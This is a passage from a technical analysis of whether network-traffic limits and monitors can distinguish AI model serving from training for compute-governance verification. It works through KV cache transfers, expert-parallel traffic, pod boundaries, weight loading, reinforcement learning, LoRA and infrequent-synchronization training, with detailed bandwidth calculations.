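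Qin and colleagues published more granular data from Kimi, a sample of 23,608 requests from one hour, with arrival times and lengths but no text. Inputs averaged 8,590 tokens and outputs only 182, because many people use Kimi to read long documents. To protect company secrets, the researchers ran their experiments on a dummy model with the architecture of Llama 2 70B. With that architecture, the KV cache for an average request takes up 2.8 GB. At the two-node experiment's rate of half a query per second, this would produce 1.4 GB/s of traffic between prefill and decode, about as much as training. Other services have shorter prompts, and the researchers warn against treating their sample as typical.

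Their data also help explain why caches spread over many machines. When a cache has room for 1,000 blocks of 512 tokens each, 34 percent of lookups succeed. With room for 50,000 blocks, 55 percent succeed, which is close to DeepSeek's figure. For the dummy model, 1,000 blocks take up 168 gigabytes and 50,000 take up 8.4 terabytes, far more than a single server's GPUs can hold. To reach the higher share, an operator has to use main memory and disks across the cluster, and requests then often need cached data from another machine.

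### Smaller caches sent over longer distances

Newer models produce less cache for the same amount of computation. Hybrid models keep full attention in a few layers only. The remaining layers look back over a short window or summarize the earlier text in a state of fixed size, so their share of the cache does not grow with the prompt. *Prefill-as-a-Service* compares six models on a server with eight H200 GPUs, dividing the size of the cache by the time that prefill takes. Converted to gigabytes per second, the results are:

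| Model | Attention | 1K-token prompt | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | full in every layer | 0.62 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | full in every layer | 0.52 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | hybrid | 0.52 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | hybrid | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Kimi Linear | hybrid | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Ring-2.5-1T | hybrid | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

A fully busy server produces cache at these rates, and an idle or partly loaded one would send less. For the longest prompts the rate can fall, because computing time grows faster than the cache. Even the lowest value in the table, 0.10 GB/s, is 100 times the testbed's limit. But a verifier who could set the limit at 1 GB/s would not flag most of the hybrid models and would flag both full-attention models at 32K tokens, although all six would be doing the same kind of work.

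Other research tries to shrink the transfer because it slows down the service. *SmartGen* (2026) notes that cloud servers usually have limited network bandwidth, and proposes sending only the parts of the cache that matter for the next tokens. It also describes an earlier system that stores the cache at two bits per value. At that precision, Llama 2 70B would need about 41 kilobytes per token instead of 328, and 10,000 tokens per second would produce 0.41 GB/s. Two operators serving the same model to similar users could therefore differ eightfold in traffic if only one compresses the cache.

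Operators can also use the savings to move the cache farther. *Prefill-as-a-Service* proposes running long prefills in one data center and decoding in another, over ordinary Ethernet. In its case study, a link of about 100 gigabits per second connects a prefill cluster of 32 H200 GPUs to a second cluster of 64 H20 GPUs, which are slower at computation. Requests with more than 19,400 uncached tokens go to the remote prefill cluster, while shorter ones stay local. About half of the requests exceed this threshold, and those average 44,000 tokens. The researchers calculated the resulting traffic of 13 gigabits per second (1.6 GB/s) from measured prefill times and cache sizes instead of recording it on the link.

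So a service could send as much data out of the building as the testbed's training runs sent between nodes. This matters for any check at the edge of a data center, where verifiers would otherwise expect only users' requests, answers and administrative traffic. nacicankaya estimated that 256 GPUs serving a DeepSeek model would send 0.77 gigabits per second of answers out of the data center, assuming a generous 250 bytes per token. The 96 GPUs in the case study would exchange about 45 times as much per GPU. Network taps could probably handle this, since the same cost estimate allows for a hundred times the expected traffic, but a traffic cap based on the size of answers would block the service.

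Sending the KV cache between data centers becomes impractical when a model uses full attention in every layer. For 512 H200 GPUs and prompts of 32K tokens, *Prefill-as-a-Service* gives KV cache traffic of 3.8 terabits per second for MiniMax-M2.5, a full-attention model, and about 170 gigabits per second for Ring-2.5-1T. Traffic between data centers may therefore depend on which model the operator is serving at the time.

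### Less computation and a different load

Caching also changes what the chips do, which matters for methods based on power measurements. DeepSeek's service skipped most of the prefill computation for 56.3 percent of its input tokens. *Prefill-as-a-Service* gives timings for a trillion-parameter hybrid model that suggest how much this shortens prefill. On eight H200 GPUs, prefill takes 1.84 seconds for 32K tokens and 0.72 seconds for 8K. If three quarters of a 32K prompt is already cached, prefill should take closer to 0.72 seconds, though somewhat longer because the new tokens still attend to the cached ones.

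Prefill is the phase of heavy computation, so reusing more of the KV cache should make bursts of high power shorter and rarer. When prefill and decode run on separate nodes, bursts on a prefill node can follow one another with no decode in between, while a decode node spends its time reading memory. A testbed GPU that alternates between the two phases may therefore have a different power profile from either kind of production node. These are inferences from the computing load, and power readings from separated nodes would be needed to confirm them.

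Cache reuse can also distort estimates of compute use. DeepSeek's service handled 776 billion tokens that day but computed only 434 billion of them without reusing cached results. A verifier that assumed every token took the same amount of computation would overestimate the work by nearly 80 percent. To prevent this error, the operator would have to declare reused tokens separately.

### Telling cache transfers from gradient synchronization

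If traffic volume no longer distinguishes serving from training, a verifier could look at the traffic's direction, its timing and the machines at each end.

In gradient synchronization, every node sends about as much as it receives, whereas in a cache transfer, a prefill node mostly sends and a decode node mostly receives. The program in the two-node experiment counted sent and received bytes separately, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin could in principle have used this asymmetry to tell the two apart. They mention asymmetry only for loading model weights, and they based their alerts on rate and volume.

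Prefix reuse can hide the imbalance between sent and received traffic. A DeepSeek prefill node that fetched 56.3 percent of its input tokens' cache from storage would receive 2.9 GB/s. If it passed on only the newly computed part, it would send 2.3 GB/s, making its traffic almost as balanced as in training. Counting the storage network separately would solve this where such a network exists. Nodes can also change roles, as in *Prefill-as-a-Service*, where the scheduler periodically converts them between prefill and decode as demand shifts. Under a limit on whole pods, there may be no measurable imbalance if every pod contains both kinds of node and exchanges cache with the other pods.

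Timing might help a verifier tell inference from training, but only if measurements are frequent enough to show single steps and requests. Calabria and colleagues describe the exchanges in training as periodic and predictable, whereas cache transfers come in bursts as prefills finish. The experiment's five-minute averages are far too coarse to show this difference. Kimi's published sample contains about 6.6 requests per second, so a five-minute average would cover nearly 2,000 requests. If they arrived independently, total traffic would vary by only a few percent from one average to the next, even with prompts of very different lengths. On a graph, it would look like the flat line that the experiment recorded for training.

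Serving software also changes the traffic pattern at finer scales. In *FlowKV*'s (2025) tests, sending the cache layer by layer took 23,469 calls per request, while the paper's new method takes one. That method uses NCCL, the Nvidia communication library that also carried the testbed's gradients, so the choice of library doesn't identify the workload either. *Prefill-as-a-Service* deliberately smooths its transfers to keep the link busy without congestion. Operators have good commercial reasons to do this, and it removes some of the bursts a timing test would rely on.

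A verifier might still be able to distinguish training from inference by which machines exchange data. Copies of a model in training exchange gradients with the same partners at every step. In Mooncake, the scheduler picks a prefill node and a decode node for each request, so over an hour one prefill node may send cache to many decode nodes. A verifier could see this in a record of how much data each machine sent to each of the others. Switches or network taps could provide that record, but byte counters on each node don't. An experiment with two nodes can't test the idea, because all traffic between them has the same two endpoints.

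No published experiment appears to have run cache transfers and gradient synchronization on the same cluster and tried to tell them apart by any of these features. Sarbakysh and Moskvin themselves list as a major unknown whether some production workloads break the assumption that inference needs far less traffic than training. Most of what a test would need is available. Calabria and colleagues specify how to generate realistic cache transfers in a laboratory, including by replaying recorded requests, which Kimi's sample could supply. A companion draft covers training traffic. However, both drafts are designed to measure network speed and include no test for identifying the workload. The inference draft also forbids running its tests on production networks, so any threshold found this way would again come from a testbed.

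## Models spread over many machines, and where to place the limit

Besides the KV cache, serving can send intermediate results between machines. A model that is too large for one node has to run on several, and the GPUs that hold its parts exchange these results for every token. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. That is too much for a server with eight H800 GPUs, which has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, but it fits on eight H20 GPUs, which have 96 gigabytes each according to LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025). The amount of data exchanged depends on how the operator divides the model, and an interconnect limit may or may not count that data, depending on where the verifier draws the boundary.

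### Three ways to divide a model

In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a run of consecutive layers and sends each token's intermediate result to the next machine. In DeepSeek-V3, whose width (also called the hidden size) is 7,168, this result takes up about 14 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Pipeline parallelism sends the least data of the three methods, but a pipeline that processes 10,000 tokens per second still sends 143 MB/s across each boundary between machines.

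Tensor parallelism splits the large matrices inside every layer. Each GPU computes part of a result, and the GPUs must add their parts together before the next step, usually twice per layer. In Llama 2 70B, with 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, the results to be added total 2.6 megabytes per token, though the links may carry more, depending on how the GPUs add them. Because the GPUs wait for each exchange, operators usually keep tensor parallelism on the fast links inside a node. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls tensor parallelism costly, and DeepSeek trained V3 without it.

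Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models. In each expert layer, a small routing network picks a few experts for each token. If those experts are on other GPUs, the token's intermediate result travels there and the experts' outputs travel back. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that experts are picked again at every layer for every token, so the destinations keep changing.

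### Expert traffic per token

The traffic that expert parallelism causes follows from four numbers:

bytes per token = hidden size × copies sent × (bytes out + bytes back) × expert layers

Zhao and colleagues give most of them for DeepSeek-V3. Each token goes to eight experts that the routing network chooses and to one shared expert that every token uses, which makes nine copies. Each number in the intermediate result takes up one byte on the way out and two on the way back. Of the model's 61 layers, 58 have experts. The result is

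7,168 × 9 × (1 + 2) × 58 ≈ 11.2 × 10^6 bytes

or 11.2 megabytes for a token that takes up about two bytes as text. (Zhao and colleagues count all 61 layers when they estimate the model's maximum speed, which would give 11.8 megabytes.)

Each of DeepSeek's decode nodes generated 14,800 tokens per second on average, so each would send 166 GB/s. It would also receive 166 GB/s, because every node sends out its own tokens and returns results for other nodes' tokens. The hardware can carry this much, since LMSYS lists eight 400-gigabit-per-second network cards for an H800 server, or 400 GB/s in each direction. Traffic would be higher in other deployments. vLLM reports 2,200 tokens per second per GPU on a cluster of H200s, which corresponds to 198 GB/s for an eight-GPU node. LMSYS' deployment on 96 H100s generated 22,300 output tokens per second per node, which corresponds to 250 GB/s.

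These figures are too high because they include copies that never leave the node. In an example from Calabria and colleagues, experts are spread over 12 nodes with eight GPUs each. If the experts are evenly distributed, one copy in twelve goes to a GPU on the same node, which reduces DeepSeek's 166 GB/s to 152. Every token needs the shared expert, so an operator can also keep it on every GPU, which reduces the traffic to 135 GB/s. The software can also send only one copy of a token to each destination node and distribute it to the GPUs there. A token with eight randomly chosen experts then goes to 5.5 other nodes on average, and the traffic falls to about 102 GB/s.

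The calculation is therefore an upper bound with respect to where the experts are located. Other assumptions could make it too low. Sending two bytes per number to the experts would add a third to the total. The 14,800 tokens are an average over a whole day, so the rate must have been higher in busy hours. DeepSeek-V3 can also propose several tokens at once and then check them, and the rejected tokens pass through the experts without counting as output. A range of 100 to 150 GB/s seems reasonable for an average hour, but nobody has published a reading from the network cards.

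Even the lower end is more than 30 times the traffic of the training runs in the two-node experiment, and about six times the 17 GB/s per server estimated earlier for the gradients of a model this size. The order is therefore reversed at the boundary of a node, where honest serving can send more traffic than gradient synchronization does.

Training such a model also adds expert traffic between nodes, since DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 64 GPUs on eight nodes during training. A verifier at the node boundary would therefore see heavy traffic during both training and serving. The balance between sending and receiving might separate gradients from KV cache transfers, but it wouldn't help here because expert traffic is balanced too. A hard limit of 1 MB/s would stop this kind of serving almost completely, since a node could generate only one token every seven to ten seconds.

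### The same service at different boundaries

Sarbakysh and Moskvin don't propose to count this traffic, because their limit applies between "nodes", and in their account of production systems a node can be a group of dozens or low hundreds of chips that together hold one copy of the model. They trace the idea to a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues for a "fixed set", a small number of chips that have fast links to each other but can't easily be networked with others. The calculation above therefore doesn't refute their argument, but it does mean that the limit they tested, between physical servers, can't be carried over to a service of this kind.

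Lucid Computing, a company that develops verification technology, proposes a more detailed boundary in its design brief *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. Its example pod is one GB200 NVL72 rack with 72 GPUs. The brief limits the pod's traffic in each direction to 1 gigabit per second (125 MB/s), averaged over a minute, or 1.7 MB/s per GPU. Lucid Computing derived this cap from the largest legitimate load it could think of, a stream of image-heavy requests at 30 to 60 MB/s. The company says an AI research tool produced these estimates, so they deserve some checking.

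The testbed measurements hold for text. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 13,386 output tokens per second per GPU. If all 72 GPUs generated at this speed and each token took 20 bytes, including packaging, the rack would send 19 MB/s, well below the cap.

The table applies Lucid Computing's per-GPU cap to four boundaries. The first three surround parts of one service, a DeepSeek model that runs on 12 nodes, four to a rack, and generates 14,800 tokens per second per node. The fourth is the GB200 rack. Expert traffic is calculated on the assumption that each copy travels separately.

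| Boundary | GPUs inside | What crosses it | Traffic per GPU | Compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node | 8 | tokens on their way to and from experts | 19 GB/s | 11,000 times above |
| One rack of four nodes | 32 | tokens on their way to and from experts | 14 GB/s | 8,000 times above |
| All 12 nodes | 96 | answers | 0.04 MB/s | about 50 times below |
| One GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | answers | 0.3 MB/s | about 6 times below |

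The reading depends mainly on whether a complete copy of the model fits inside the boundary. Moving the boundary from a node to the whole group changes the reading by a factor of about 500,000, although the service is the same. A boundary around an ordinary rack hardly helps, because two thirds of the experts are still outside it.

The last two rows also assume that prefill happens inside the boundary. If it doesn't, the KV cache must cross the boundary too. DeepSeek's daily figures correspond to 95 prefill nodes for 131 decode nodes, so a group of 12 decode nodes would need about nine prefill nodes, and the boundary would have to enclose 168 GPUs instead of 96. The usual wiring makes this difficult. In the reference layout that Calabria and colleagues describe for clusters of up to about 2,048 chips, an expert group sits behind one switch or very few, but prefill and decode nodes sit behind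 different switches. A limit placed at those switches would block the cache without affecting the expert traffic.

Some operators have little reason to build such wide groups. LMSYS warns in its post on the H20 that spreading prefill over several nodes can delay the first token of an answer beyond the promised time. An operator that keeps prefill on single H20 servers sends no expert traffic between nodes in that phase, while another that serves the same model on H800s must use several nodes. A verifier who knows only which model is running therefore can't tell whether to expect expert traffic between nodes during prefill.

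### How much training fits inside the boundary

A wider boundary allows honest serving, but the limit does not restrict training that happens inside it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list this among the drawbacks of the mechanism. How serious it is depends on how much computation the GPUs in one pod can do, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

For a GB200 rack, Lucid Computing assumes 2.88 × 10^17 FLOP per second, which is 40 percent of a peak of 7.2 × 10^17 at one byte per number. That peak includes sparsity, a shortcut that skips half of the multiplications and that ordinary training doesn't use. Without it, the peak is half as high, or about 5 × 10^15 per GPU. Over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the rack could then do

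72 × 5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Lucid Computing's figure would double this. The 40 percent comes from large published runs such as the training of Llama 3 405B, where the reported share was 38 to 43 percent. That run used two bytes per number, so training at one byte may not reach the same share of the higher peak. These inputs support only a rough estimate of about 10^24.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26. A rack would need more than two years to reach the first threshold and about 22 years to reach the second. Training inside a single pod is therefore a minor problem under those laws, but it would be a serious one under the draft treaty that MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposed in 2025, which would ban training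 runs above 10^24 FLOP. One rack could reach that limit in 80 days without sending any gradients over the boundary.

A smaller boundary allows less computation inside it. At the same 40 percent of the peak that LMSYS gives for the H800, one eight-GPU node could do 5 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days, and the group of 12 nodes could do 6 × 10^23. An agreement with a low threshold would therefore need a boundary around each node, but that is where serving a large mixture-of-experts model exceeds the limit by the widest margin.

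Memory limits what can be trained inside a pod, but it would not rule out a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Lucid Computing assumes that training takes 8 to 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the records the training method keeps. A model of that size would then need 5.4 to 10.7 terabytes, and the rack's GPUs have 13.5. Zhao and colleagues put the training compute for V3 at 250 billion FLOP per token. At that rate, the rack could train such a model on about 4.5 trillion tokens in 90 days.

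Lucid Computing says its design doesn't cover this case, or fine-tuning or reinforcement learning within one pod. The design is meant to prevent operators from training models much larger than those the pods are allowed to serve. The company's example is a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the assumed size of today's largest. Training it would take at least 480 terabytes of memory, the capacity of 36 racks, so the racks would have to exchange data within the cap. The company estimates that this would make training at least 350 times slower. Raising the cap would reduce that factor proportionally. At 10 gigabits per second, which an operator with prefill in another rack might request, it would be 35.

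The design also calls for a router that assigns every request to a random pod, so that pods can't easily work together on one training run. This makes honest serving less efficient, because a later message in a conversation usually arrives at a pod that doesn't hold the earlier part in its KV cache, and that pod has to process the conversation from the beginning. DeepSeek took 56.3 percent of its input tokens from a cache. Without any reuse, it would have had to compute 608 billion input tokens that day instead of 266 billion, or 2.3 times as many. The loss would be smaller in practice, since every pod could keep the most common prefixes. Lucid Computing expects some effect on performance and says that it needs more research, but it considers only the traffic when it claims that an honest operator wouldn't notice the cap.

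### Loading weights and adding replicas

Even a boundary around the whole serving group lets one kind of large transfer through, because every new replica (another complete copy of the model) has to receive the weights. In the deployment LMSYS describes for the newer GB300 racks, software adds, replaces and restarts instances automatically.

At Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB/s, loading DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per weight takes an hour and a half. Loading a model with 6 trillion parameters, the company's example of a large current model, takes more than 13 hours. The rise in demand that made another replica necessary may be over before the model has loaded. Loading DeepSeek-V3 in five minutes would take 2.2 GB/s, about the rate of the training runs in the experiment.

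Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest one exception for loading, in which the verifier checks the total transferred over a longer period instead of the momentary rate. Their own volume alert of 2 gigabytes per hour would be much too strict for this, since loading DeepSeek-V3 once would use up two weeks' allowance. But one load a day averages only 7.8 MB/s, far below Lucid Computing's cap. Averaging over a day instead of a minute would therefore let an operator occasionally load weights quickly. It would also let any other data through at the same speed until the day's allowance ran out.

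The proposed exception for infrequent bursts suits an operator with steady demand, but not one that adds and removes replicas all day. The proposed trusted server would confirm that the weights belong to a permitted model before passing them on. This gives the verifier the most certainty, but it puts the weights, probably the operator's most valuable secret, on a machine that the other side has to trust. Every new version would also have to pass through that machine before going into service.

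Loading sends data only into the pod, so it may be simpler to limit outgoing data alone. A tight limit of this kind would still slow training across pods but would not affect loading. Operators already have some experience with such limits. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention that Anthropic's security measures include controls on outgoing bandwidth to make weights harder to steal. The method fails if a new replica copies its weights from a running replica in another pod instead of from storage, because the burst then has to leave that pod.

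An operator could also keep the weights on disks inside the pod, so that a restart wouldn't cause traffic across the boundary. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists about 15 terabytes of local storage for each tray (a server with four GPUs), or 276 terabytes for a rack of 18 trays. Lucid Computing wants to restrict such storage because it would also be useful for training, and gives its example pod only 4 terabytes. That is enough for DeepSeek-V3 but not for the 6-trillion-parameter model the pod is designed for, which takes up 6 terabytes. A spare copy in main memory would help with software restarts, but a power cut would erase it, and reloading the weights under the cap would take 13 hours.

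### Prototypes and their hardware

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor, which counts traffic in software on two A100 servers, is the most fully described prototype. It raises alerts. They recommend a hard cap but don't report testing one. They also mention that the engineering company Amodo built a prototype in 2026 that limits bandwidth at the tray level using data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors. They regard its success as support for interconnect limits, but they name neither the DPU model nor the workloads. The Amodo prototype is evidence that a network card can enforce a limit, but it doesn't show whether a production service could work acceptably under one.

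On a GB200 rack, a limit of this kind would cover less than "tray level" suggests. According to NVIDIA, each tray has two BlueField-3 DPUs for storage and management and four ordinary network cards for computing across racks. A limit on the DPUs alone would slow down weight loading but leave gradients sent between racks unrestricted. A limit on all six cards would cover both. Neither would affect the expert traffic between trays in the same rack, which runs over NVLink and could reach almost 570 GB/s per tray at the speeds LMSYS measured. The limit would in effect apply to the rack rather than the tray. That suits honest serving, but a verifier who believed that the limit confined training to four GPUs would be wrong, because training could use all 72 GPUs in the rack.

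Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a related experiment, which tested whether a device could compute a fingerprint of every packet on a 400-gigabit link, as a verifier would need for later recomputation. The experiment used a BlueField-3 DPU and a server with a 32-core AMD processor. The DPU reached only 162 gigabits per second, because each packet had to pass through its memory twice. The server kept up with the full link for packets of 1,500 bytes or more.

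These tests used artificial traffic, with no AI model running. Counting bytes takes much less work than computing fingerprints, so the DPU's slow result isn't evidence against using DPUs to enforce limits. But it suggests that a verifier who wanted to both limit traffic and record it at full speed would need more than this one card.

Lucid Computing's design is so far the only one at the level of the pod. The company says it has neither built the design nor had testers attack it, and plans a trial at a partner's cluster. Besides the cap and the router, the design would require operators to move web searches, code execution and other tools out of the pod, which the company calls the most burdensome part for model developers.

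The cap would also tie the hardware to one use. NVIDIA equips a GB300 rack with 72 network cards of 800 gigabits per second each, and 1 gigabit per second is less than a fifty-thousandth of their combined capacity. An operator that serves users by day and runs permitted training across racks at night would have to assign each rack to one of those uses, or have the verifier lift and restore the cap at every switch.

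No one has reported running a model across several nodes on any of these prototypes while a limit was in force. The GB200 rack would be a good first place to test this, because a complete copy of DeepSeek's model fits inside. A trial could cap the rack's outside links, replay a day of real requests with replicas starting and stopping, and count the late answers.

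## How production training differs from testbed training

Honest serving can send far more data between nodes than the two-node experiment suggested, and some kinds of training send much less than the runs in that experiment. Either can narrow the difference in traffic between serving and training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured short fine-tuning runs that mostly used fully sharded training, so whether their result holds in a real data center depends on how much of the training there resembles those runs.

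### What fully sharded training sends

In fully sharded training, each GPU stores only a slice of the weights and fetches the rest from the others, layer by layer. It discards the fetched weights after use to save memory, so it usually has to fetch them again for the backward pass. Finally the GPUs add up their gradients, and each receives the sums for its own slice. In every step, the weights therefore cross the network twice and the gradients once. If the GPUs are on N nodes, each node already holds 1/N of the model, so it sends about

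bytes per step = 3 × parameters × bytes per parameter × (N − 1) / N

For Llama 3.1 8B on two nodes, at two bytes per parameter, this comes to 24 GB per step. The 2 to 3 GB/s in most of the training graphs would mean steps of 8 to 12 seconds.

Traffic is proportional to the number of parameters and the bytes per parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, all experts count, including those that process few tokens. Adding nodes has less effect because the last factor is one half for two nodes and approaches one for many, so a node in a large cluster sends at most twice as much per step as a node in the testbed. Step time matters more, because the gradients are the same size whether a node has processed a thousand tokens or a million since the last exchange. Processing more tokens per step lengthens the step and lowers the average traffic rate.

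Large runs can't rely on this method alone. Training Llama 3.1 405B with it alone would require each node to send 2.4 terabytes per step. At the 6.2 seconds per step that Scher and Thiergart used, this is about 390 GB/s, almost the full capacity of a server with eight 400-gigabit network cards. Developers therefore spread each copy of a large model over a fixed group of nodes and synchronize gradients between the copies.

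Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 GPUs. If each copy of the model occupied 16 nodes, there were 128 copies, and each node would send about 100 GB per step, or 16 GB/s, to pass the gradients around a ring. That is five to eight times the testbed's rate, for a model 50 times as large. These figures are calculated, not measured, and leave out the intermediate results that nodes within a copy exchange, but they support the claim that conventional training of a large model produces at least as much traffic per node as the testbed runs.

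A run of this size also stops often. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Meta's count of 419 hardware failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. One failed GPU can halt the whole run until the operator restarts it from a saved checkpoint. The flat line in the testbed graphs would then have gaps, each followed by a burst as the weights reload.

### Reinforcement learning

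Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. The model generates several answers, called rollouts, to each problem. A checking program or another model scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The machines that generate answers must then receive the new weights before the next round can use the updated model.

Generation usually takes up most of this cycle, especially when answers are long. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) found that generation took 49 percent of step time for answers of ordinary length and 58 percent for long chains of reasoning. The earlier studies they cite report shares from about 70 to over 90 percent. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters. According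 to *SortedRL* (2026), a round of generation for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. If the same GPUs alternate between generation and training, a monitor that records five-minute averages would show several readings that look like inference before each update.

Operators can also give the two jobs to separate machines. For its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, lists 20 nodes for generation and 8 for training. The training nodes spent 75 percent of their time waiting for data. The report puts inference at about five times the compute of training, but if only the busy quarter of the training nodes' time counts, the ratio is ten. (The same method reproduces the factor of 14 that it gives for the 7-billion-parameter model.)

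Gradient traffic like the testbed's would have appeared on 8 of the 28 nodes for about a quarter of the time, or 7 percent of all node-hours. A detector could classify all of those hours correctly and still count 93 percent of a training run as inference or idle time. This is a problem for compute accounting, where the verifier adds up chip-hours by use.

It's not clear that a verifier could tell these generating nodes from nodes that serve users. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, call generation functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment. Gholipour and colleagues point to some differences. When the trainer has to wait for a complete batch, the slowest answers delay training, and serving users involves no such wait. In a test in *EfficientRollout*, 99 percent of the answers were ready within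 30 seconds but the last one took 88, so the load dropped at the end of the round. This pattern would probably be much weaker in systems that overlap generation with training, because they keep more of their GPUs busy.

*FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) gives enough figures to calculate the traffic. Yao and He trained a 125-billion-parameter model to write software, using one node for training and three to generate the model's attempts, or rollouts. Each node had eight B200 GPUs. A cycle took 22.4 minutes on average. The trainer spent about 16 minutes on forward and backward passes, five and a half minutes waiting for rollouts and 19 seconds sending out weights. Generation continued throughout, except during weight updates.

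| What crosses between nodes | Size per cycle | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | none | none |
| New weights, to each generating node | about 260 GB | 190 MB/s |
| Records of which experts each token used | about 37 GB | 28 MB/s |
| The tokens themselves | about 0.1 GB | 0.1 MB/s |

The trainer runs on a single node, so no gradients leave it. The expert records let the trainer send each token through the same experts as during generation, and they take up 960 bytes per token, hundreds of times the size of the token itself. Sending out the weights is the largest transfer and would easily set off both of the testbed's alerts. But it resembles the permitted loading of a model in direction and size. The main difference is that it recurs after every update, with different weights each time. The trusted server that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest for loading could detect this difference,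 but an alert based on volume could not.

Production runs can be far larger than those on Yao and He's small system. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 GB300 GPUs. If all of them ran throughout, they provided about 7 million GPU-hours, a third of what Meta's 16,384 older GPUs provided in 54 days. The run produced over 100 million rollouts, and the model was still improving as Reflection added compute. A limit that allowed such a run would not cover an important source of new capabilities.

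Sending out the weights of a trillion-parameter model takes tens to hundreds of seconds with existing software, according to *fabric-lib* (2025). The paper's own method sends them from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in 1.3 seconds. At one byte per parameter, each eight-GPU training node would send at least 24 GB/s during the burst, but only about 0.1 GB/s averaged over five minutes. Because the peak rate varies with the software, a verifier would get steadier readings from the total volume sent, which depends on the size of the model and the number of copies.

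The route that new weights take from the training machines to the generating machines also varies. In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), 8 GPUs train and 16 generate, and the new weights are sent after every update. *Laminar* (2025) places relay machines between the two groups, and each generating machine can fetch weights from them at any time, so the transfers need not be synchronized. *RLBoost* (2025) notes that on public clouds the weights may have to travel over the slower frontend network, even within one data center. *TensorHub* (2026) includes a test with the generating machines in a different data center from the trainer. A sensor on the network between training GPUs would miss the weight transfers in some of these setups, and a sensor at the edge of the building would record them only when the generating machines are in a different data center.

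### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights and trains a small correction to some of its matrices. The correction is the product of two narrow matrices. For a matrix that turns d_in numbers into d_out numbers, the correction has r × (d_in + d_out) trainable parameters instead of d_in × d_out, where the rank r is a small number that the developer chooses.

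Take Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, with a rank of 16 for the matrices that compute queries and values. The query matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096, and the value matrix turns 4,096 into 1,024. The trainable parameters are

16 × (4,096 + 4,096 + 4,096 + 1,024) × 32 ≈ 6.8 × 10^6

or less than 0.1 percent of the model. At two bytes each, their gradients take up 14 megabytes per step instead of 16 gigabytes. That is about the size of ten images from the testbed's image service.

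Traffic falls this far only if every node holds all the frozen weights. In a fully sharded run, the nodes would still have to collect those weights for the forward and backward passes, so the 24 GB per step would fall only to about 16 GB. The setup a verifier encounters depends on the operator's hardware. A model with 8 billion parameters fits on one modern GPU, so operators have little reason to shard it for LoRA, but a very large model may have to be sharded.

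Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether LoRA could be used for pretraining. Developers mostly use LoRA to adapt existing models, so its importance depends on which rule a verifier has to check. According to Rahman, the draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team also bans fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP, so it would cover large LoRA runs.

### Training with infrequent synchronization

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, also updates all the weights, but the copies of the model synchronize much less often. Each copy takes a number of local steps on its own data. The copies then average the changes in their weights since the last synchronization, and all continue from the result. These changes take up about as much space as ordinary gradients, so exchanging them once every H steps cuts average traffic by roughly a factor of H. The link can be idle between exchanges.

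In the two-node study, each node trained its own copy of Llama 3.1 8B and synchronized every 500 steps. Total traffic between the nodes fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The graphs show occasional bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s separated by long periods with no traffic, rather than a continuous 2 GB/s. These bursts were still at least 150 times the alert level of 1 MB/s, so the monitor detected the run.

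The hundredfold reduction is smaller than expected from the synchronization schedule. Each node sends 12 TB over 500 conventional steps, according to the formula for fully sharded training, while one synchronization at four bytes per parameter sends 32 GB, nearly 400 times less. Sarbakysh and Moskvin don't give the number of steps for this comparison, and runs of different lengths could explain the discrepancy. If the bursts are five-minute averages, each one carried 45 to 60 GB, so 100 GB would be only about two synchronizations, which is very few events to base the result on. Even so, one burst of that size is more than 20 times the hourly allowance of 2 GB.

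Whether this detection works in production depends more on the threshold than on DiLoCo. The bursts stood out because text inference on the testbed sent only about 10 kB/s. DeepSeek's prefill nodes may send 1.1 to 5.2 GB/s of KV cache, and a limit high enough to allow that traffic would not have flagged any of the bursts. The verifier would then need to use a boundary that KV cache transfers do not cross, or find another way to recognize training.

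Operators can have ordinary reasons to synchronize infrequently. Rahman describes a newer variant, from researchers at Google and elsewhere, that keeps training when some hardware fails and can combine different kinds of chips. If such methods became common for runs that span several data centers, a verifier would encounter them even when no one was trying to hide anything.

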